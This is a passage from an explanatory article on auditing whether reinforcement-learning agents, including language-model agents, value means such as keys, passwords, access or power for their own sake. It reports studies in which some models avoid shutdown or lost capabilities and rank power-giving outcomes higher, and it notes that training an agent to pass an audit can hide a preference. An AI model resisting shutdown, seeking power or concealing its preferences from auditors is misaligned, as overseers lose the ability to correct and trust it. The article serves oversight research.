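The earlier figure of 50 percent error comes from *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, which measured the critics of simulated walking robots. These critics fitted their training targets closely, even on unseen data. But the targets were built partly from the critic's own earlier estimates, so a critic could match them and still be far from the true returns. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) also reports that critics fit actual returns poorly. Searching among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fitted better led to agents with higher returns. Even a poor critic is useful for training, though, since agents trained without one in the earlier study earned almost ten times less reward.

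These errors occurred in situations the agents regularly encountered. If training never included a useless key, a high estimate for one could be an arbitrary guess.

Any excess value is an error in the critic's forecast, so the auditor can't simply separate errors from values, but can instead check whether the error consistently follows the key. If the key-specific excess varies between levels with a standard deviation of 4 points, a single set of matched levels can't establish an excess of 2. With 100 independent sets, the standard error of the average is 0.4, so an average of 2 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

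Averaging doesn't remove an error that occurs in every level. For example, the critic might raise its estimate for anything that appears in the inventory display. To check, the auditor can put a different object of similar size and color there. If that object also adds 2 points to the estimate, the increase isn't specific to keys.

Errors can also hide an attachment. Suppose the agent will earn 10 points in a level whether or not it has a useless key, and the critic estimates 6 without the key and 10 with it. An auditor who checked only the estimate with the key would find it correct. Comparing the two estimates shows that the key wrongly adds 4 points.

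Another check is to freeze the actor and train several new critics on the same episodes, each starting from different random weights. If some score the useless key at 8 and others at 0, the training data didn't determine the score, and a high score in the original critic may be an accident. If they all score it near 8, something about the data or the network's design favors that score.

If the critic gives an accidental score to a situation that never occurred in training, that score can't have influenced the actor, because the actor learned only from the critic's estimates for situations it encountered. Before concluding that the agent wants useless keys, the auditor has to check whether the agent pursues them.

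### One agent or every agent trained that way?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem, which suggested that they preferred to generalize by color rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze, training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. In each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the training levels.

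When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, others still chose the gem, and most found their way as well as before. This is probably because of how images store color. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green values. An agent that uses green can see a green line but not a red one, so it may appear to prefer shapes.

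To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents chose each about equally often, and their choices accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but does not rule out others.

Out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one training run in 500 produces such an agent, an auditor who examines 100 agents has an 82 percent chance of finding none, and would need to examine about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

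An audit of one agent is weak evidence about another, even if the code and training settings are identical. The auditor needs to examine the exact agent that will be deployed and repeat the audit if developers retrain it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that repeating training hundreds of times would be infeasible for the largest AI models.

Attributions can also vary between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable, but the average describes what a training method tends to produce, so an auditor studying one agent still has to examine that agent.

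### Candidates nobody thought of

An auditor might never think to list the green values of pixels as something an agent could pursue. Attribution is supposed to help find such overlooked targets, but the evidence from image classifiers is discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to rely on irrelevant signals. One network learned to estimate bone age in X-rays from a hospital tag, and others relied on stripes or a blurred background.

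When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the maps highlighted it. The maps were much less useful for the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not use it, which would cause false alarms.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw explanations of its predictions, and some were warned about possible irrelevant signals. Only one type of explanation, a method that tests for named concepts, led participants to clearly reject the flawed classifiers, and only when they had been warned. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and suggests that some may be effective at detecting unknown signals.

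Abstract candidates, such as having many options open or plenty of time left, are harder still because they don't correspond to any particular set of pixels. Attribution might spread the credit over doors, corridors and a clock without making the common factor obvious. Someone who already suspects that the agent values open options can test this by locking doors that lead nowhere useful, but they need that suspicion to know what to test.

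To depend less on a list, the auditor can alter many levels at random, run the agent in each, and look for what the levels with the largest excess values have in common. This could reveal an unexpected attachment, but only to something the random alterations include.

If developers train an agent until it passes the audit, they may remove the signal without removing the value. Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations that attribution maps can change almost arbitrarily while a network's predictions hardly change.

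### Is it better just to run the agent?

An auditor who can build a level with a useless key can watch what the agent does in it. This needs no access to the critic, which developers may have deleted, and it tests the behavior that overseers care about. In CoinRun, moving the coin gave a clear result while researchers were still debating the attribution maps.

Running the agent can also take little compute. In the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, so a test on 1,000 levels required only about 4,000 decisions. A critic audit with 1,000 sets of four matched levels needs about as many estimates. But if the auditor also has to measure the return with 256 runs from each level, the audit needs over a million more runs. The full audit includes running the agent, so it can't take less compute than running the agent alone.

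The critic can help explain ambiguous behavior. An agent might collect surplus keys because it values them or because it follows a fixed routine. If its critic gives surplus keys no value, the routine is the more likely explanation. The critic can also evaluate situations that the agent avoids, and it gives a numerical estimate of value, whereas behavior may show only which of two objects the agent reaches first.

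The critic is most useful when the environment is hard to alter. Suppose an auditor has camera recordings from a warehouse robot and wants to know whether the robot values charging stations for themselves. Rebuilding the warehouse would be expensive, but the auditor could edit the recordings to show a station that is blocked off or has no power, then run the critic on them. This would be less reliable than a real test, because the edited images may look unnatural and the auditor can't know the return without running the robot, unless it is obviously zero.

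Varying the training environments is a third option, and it can prevent the problem instead of just detecting it. As the CoinRun and Keys and Chests experiments showed, developers may need to vary only a small share of the levels. This is often the best use of a limited budget if training takes little compute and the developers know what to vary. A single run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor in the simplified maze, but 40 hours in the original. The developers also have to test the new agent, because retraining may give it new preferences.

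Attribution is most useful here for suggesting what to vary, such as the distance between the coin and the end wall in CoinRun. Someone still had to move the coin to find out whether the agent was following the coin or the wall. An auditor who examines only the critic also has to change something, because the evidence comes from comparing the critic's estimates before and after the change.

### Which mistake is worse?

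The table sorts the main failures by the mistake they usually cause.

| What goes wrong | Usual mistake | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights an object that the network ignores | False alarm | Removing the object and running the critic again |
| The critic overestimates unfamiliar levels in general | False alarm | Matched levels without the key, or with a different object |
| The critic's underestimate cancels out the value it gives the key | False reassurance | Matched levels without the key |
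| The actor pursues something that the critic ignores | False reassurance | Running the agent |
| The audit covered a different training run | Either | Auditing the agent that will be deployed |
| Nobody listed the thing that the agent values | False reassurance | Random alterations and a search for large excess values |
| Developers trained the agent to pass the audit | False reassurance | Tests that played no part in training |

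False reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm, because it ends the investigation, while a false alarm at the attribution stage only leads to another test. Suppose an auditor screens 200 features, and the agent values 4 of them intrinsically. A loose threshold flags all 4 along with 40 others, while a strict one flags 2 along with 5 others. The loose threshold requires 37 more path-removal tests, but the strict one leaves 2 of the 4 intrinsically valued features unexamined.

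False alarms do more harm at later stages. If developers retrain an agent because of an unfounded verdict, they may replace it with one whose preferences nobody has tested. It therefore makes sense to test candidates on slight evidence but require strong evidence before reaching a verdict. If an audit finds nothing, the auditor should report which candidates, alterations and training run it covered, so that nobody mistakes an untested possibility for one the audit ruled out.

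## Can the audit be applied to language-model agents?

An auditor can examine a language-model agent's critic only if the developers trained one and kept it, and many never train one. The auditor could instead examine the reward model, the language model's internal forecast of success, or its stated preferences, but each of these measures something different from a critic's estimate.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, including any tool output, and each new token is an action. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. *EVPO* (2026) points out that the return from every state then equals the final reward if the discount factor is 1. The critic therefore estimates the probability that the agent will succeed, given the text so far.

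### Is there a critic to examine?

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as PPO with a different way of computing advantages. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

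If three of the four answers GRPO samples for a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The average reward replaces the critic's estimate, but only for the prompt as a whole. If the agent obtains a password halfway through a task, GRPO produces no value estimate for that moment, so there is nothing to attribute to the password.

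An instrumental value can still become intrinsic when training uses no critic. If an agent fetches a password it doesn't need and then completes the task, GRPO reinforces the fetching along with the agent's other actions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained to reason at length, gives two reasons for using GRPO, a method without a critic (usually called a value model in this literature). A value model is about as large as the language model itself, so it requires a lot of computation. Predicting the final reward from a partial answer is also hard when the language model may later revise what it has written. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), from another developer, also mentions avoiding the computation a value model requires. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results with GRPO, but also two projects, TinyZero and VC-PPO, that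 used forms of PPO.

ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) kept the value model and scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a method without a critic, scored more than 10 points below VAPO on the same base model. VAPO trained the value model on the final reward instead of on the model's own later estimates. With a common PPO setting, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the value model learns almost entirely from its own estimates.

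VAPO's critic therefore doesn't learn in the step-by-step way that gave the key its value in the maze example. A useful password still gets a high score because agents that have it succeed more often, but the score doesn't show whether the critic's estimate depends on what the password is for.

Developers don't always gain much from a critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared critic-free GRPO with VC-PPO on six mathematics tests, training each three times. GRPO averaged 49.96 percent and VC-PPO averaged 50.85 percent. But Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that a carefully designed critic matched or beat a group-based method while using only one answer per prompt.

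When developers do train a critic, they often don't keep it. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most people who used PPO deployed only the policy, and that trainers either did not save or did not release the critic. These papers describe methods that developers chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their leading models.

### A value model kept from training

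The agent in *T1* (2026) may be the best candidate for a critic audit. Its developers used PPO to train it to carry out command-line tasks. In one run, the actor and critic started from the same 122-billion-parameter model, and the developers describe the trained critic as that run's lasting contribution. They also used an already trained critic to start later runs. In the full pipeline, reinforcement learning raised the average reward on a set of long tasks by 4.3 points, or 18.2 percent.

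Attribution on such a critic would divide the predicted chance of success among parts of the transcript. Suppose an agent has to look up a fact in a locked database, and getting the password normally raises the critic's estimate from 0.2 to 0.8. The auditor adds an error message to the transcript showing that the database no longer exists, so the true chance of success is 0. If the critic now estimates 0.1 without the password and 0.6 with it, the password-specific excess is 0.5.

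The auditor needs the critic from the end of the final run, since an earlier one predicts how often an earlier version of the agent would succeed. Some critics also receive information that the agent never sees. Qi and colleagues let their critic read the reference answer or the grading rubric during training. If attribution gives the rubric most of the credit, that shows what the critic relies on but not what the agent responds to.

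It also makes sense to check how well the critic predicts returns before attributing its estimates. *EVPO* uses explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's estimates account for. A negative value means the critic predicts returns worse than a constant guess would. *EVPO* found that the sign of explained variance reliably predicted whether a critic helped or hurt training.

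As in the mazes, the critic normally influences the agent's choices only through training. *Don't throw away your value model!* proposes an exception, using the value model to guide a search through possible continuations while the system writes. If the critic in such a system overvalued passwords, it could directly lead the agent to look for more of them, so auditing it would be much more important.

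### A reward model

A reward model usually scores a finished response, so attribution divides up the reward itself rather than a prediction of future reward. The auditor can therefore check directly whether the model rewards means to an end. For example, the auditor could compare two responses that complete the same task, one of which also obtains administrator access but never uses it. If the reward model scores the response with the unused access higher, it may be rewarding access for its own sake.

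*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a way to trace such a difference. The reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a single score. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, sits inside it. *IR³* (2026) uses a similar breakdown to audit a reconstructed reward function:

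score ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + …

Here f is the activity of a feature and ω is its weight, the amount each unit of activity adds to the score. If a feature for broad access has a weight of 0.2 and an activity of 2, it contributes 0.4 points. The auditor still has to check that the feature responds to access and not just to technical language.

The first approach examines the reward model itself, while *IR³* examines a reward function reconstructed by inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so a reconstruction can explain an agent's behavior without being the reward that produced it.

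Even a correct breakdown of the actual reward model shows only what training rewarded. The CoinRun agent received a reward for getting the coin but learned to run right, so the auditor still has to test what the agent learned. For part of some language models' training, a program, not a reward model, checks the answers, and the auditor can read the program's rules. DeepSeek-R1's rules, for instance, rewarded both correct answers and the right response format.

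### Forecasts inside the language model

A language model without a critic may still contain information about how likely it is to succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for this information by training a probe, a small network, to predict the final reward from the model's internal activity. They trained the probe with TD learning, as one would train a critic, but left the language model unchanged.

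The probe worked about as well when it used less than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons. To test what these neurons do, the researchers set the top 1 percent to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead, average accuracy was 74.6 percent.

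The loss was also fairly specific to reasoning. Removing the neurons in one layer lowered accuracy on a second set of mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 percent, but accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

These results show that the neurons matter for reasoning, but that may be because they carry other information the model needs, rather than because they predict success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activity. They also have not yet established how much the selection of neurons changes when the probe is trained on different samples of answers.

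Attribution on the probe would break down a forecast of success, which may mostly reflect how hard the question looks before the model starts its answer. To audit values, the experiment would have to measure choices instead of accuracy. One could take the value neurons' activity from a transcript where the agent has the password, insert it into a transcript where the agent lacks it, and see whether the agent stops looking for the password. That would test whether the forecast affects what the agent pursues, though the inserted activity might also carry other information about the password.

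### Do preferences for means follow from preferences for outcomes?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for instrumental value without a critic. They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. In one experiment, they wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible outcomes. One scenario's first starting state leads to the good outcome 70 percent of the time, and its second leads there 20 percent of the time.

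If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, their utilities should follow from those of the outcomes. With no discounting, and with utilities of 10 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one, the starting states should have utilities of 7 and 2:

U(start) = p × U(good) + (1 − p) × U(bad)

If the model instead gives the first starting state a utility of 9, no rewards for the two outcomes can fit all four numbers exactly. Checking for such a mismatch is a behavioral version of the critic audit, because it tests whether a model values a means more than its consequences justify. It uses the model's own utilities for comparison, whereas the critic audit uses returns that the agent actually earned.

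Mazeika and colleagues searched for the outcome rewards that best explained each model's utilities and measured the remaining error. The error was much smaller for larger models, but it stayed high when they replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They concluded that language models value some things as means to an end.

The realistic scenarios support that conclusion, but the unrealistic ones are harder to interpret. A model that values hard work only for the promotion should assign it less utility once it accepts that hard work backfires. If its utilities don't fit the altered probabilities, the model may not have taken those probabilities into account, or it may value hard work for itself. The high error in the unrealistic scenarios shows that the good fit in the realistic ones was not automatic. It does not show whether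 the models would give up a means once it stopped working, which a path-removal test measures.

The same study found that most models' utilities were moderately correlated with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI. That correlation alone cannot show whether the models value power for its own sake. To find out, an auditor would have to apply the test of starting states and outcomes to power specifically.

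### Are stated preferences good evidence?

Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, in which a model says which of two options it prefers and nothing happens as a result. They also required the model to pick one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this requirement explained their finding that models value lives in some countries more than in others. A four-point scale with no neutral answer produced a ranking of countries, but a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint gave very different results.

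Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by presenting every pair of options in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" when it has no preference comes out as indifferent. This doesn't rule out a slight leaning that the model would disregard if it could call the options equal.

A model may rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to bring about the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. Language models judging blind preferred that work 51.2 percent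 of the time, close to chance.

The models could do better work, since adding a direct appeal for effort produced the preferred version 76.8 percent of the time. The promised outcomes sometimes mattered too. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the work over work with no stated outcome only 40.5 percent of the time. The experiment shows that these utilities predict effort poorly, but it did not test whether they predict an agent's choice between actions. A model might write equally well for two sponsors and still choose between them consistently when asked.

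Language models do show preferences when their choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. These results make it harder to dismiss the preferences as a product of hypothetical questions, though the experiment didn't distinguish preferences for means from preferences for ends.

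### Cutting a route in words

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) came closer to a path-removal test. The researchers asked eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 points and warned them that choosing 3 would bring a penalty, such as being shut down or losing capabilities. The severity of the penalty ranged from 0 to 10. A model might avoid these penalties only because they would prevent it from earning points later, so the researchers ran the test again, this time telling the models that it was the final round.

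The results varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded almost as before. GPT-4o became less sensitive to losing computing power but more sensitive to human oversight. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers interpret as partial support for an instrumental explanation.

That last result is weaker than it seems. The coefficient for GPT-5 changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, while the number of answers fell from 550 to 110. With a fifth of the data, an unchanged effect would typically give a p-value of about 0.06, and the slightly smaller effect would give about 0.13. The reported value was 0.15, so the smaller sample explains most of the loss of statistical significance.

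The original prompts also never mentioned later rounds, so the models had little reason to expect any. A model that kept avoiding shutdown after the added sentence ruled them out may have treated the two prompts as equivalent. The researchers could not carry out most of the threatened consequences either, and a model may have doubted that anything would happen.

### What carries over from the mazes

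Matched comparisons carry over well to language-model agents. An auditor can edit a transcript more easily than build a maze, and can estimate the true chance of success by running the agent many times from the same point. If the agent uses tools, this requires restoring the same files and programs before each run. Where possible, the auditor should show that the route is broken through a tool's output, since an agent has less reason to doubt an error message than an unexplained statement in the prompt.

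The auditor also has to consider what a language-model agent believes, which was hardly a problem with the maze agents. If an agent keeps looking for the password after reading that the database is gone, it may want the password itself, or it may not believe the message. A value model or probe that forecasts the agent's success could help here. If the forecast falls to nearly 0 and the agent still looks for the password, disbelief becomes a less likely explanation. If the forecast stays high, the auditor can't tell whether the agent doubts the message or the forecast just doesn't reflect it.

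Features are also harder to isolate in transcripts. A chest occupies a few squares of a maze, but information about access to a database may be spread over many sentences. Deleting those sentences can leave text that makes no sense, and a feature that seems to represent access may respond to any discussion of security. It is therefore better to compare complete, plausible transcripts than transcripts with words removed.

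The critic has a smaller role even when developers keep it, because a language model learns from vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. The language-model agent that picked up useless keys may have acquired the habit from that text. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that many of the preferences they found are not easily explained by training objectives. A critic trained later could predict rewards accurately without reflecting such a preference. The main evidence about language-model agents therefore has to come from what they do when the means no longer helps.
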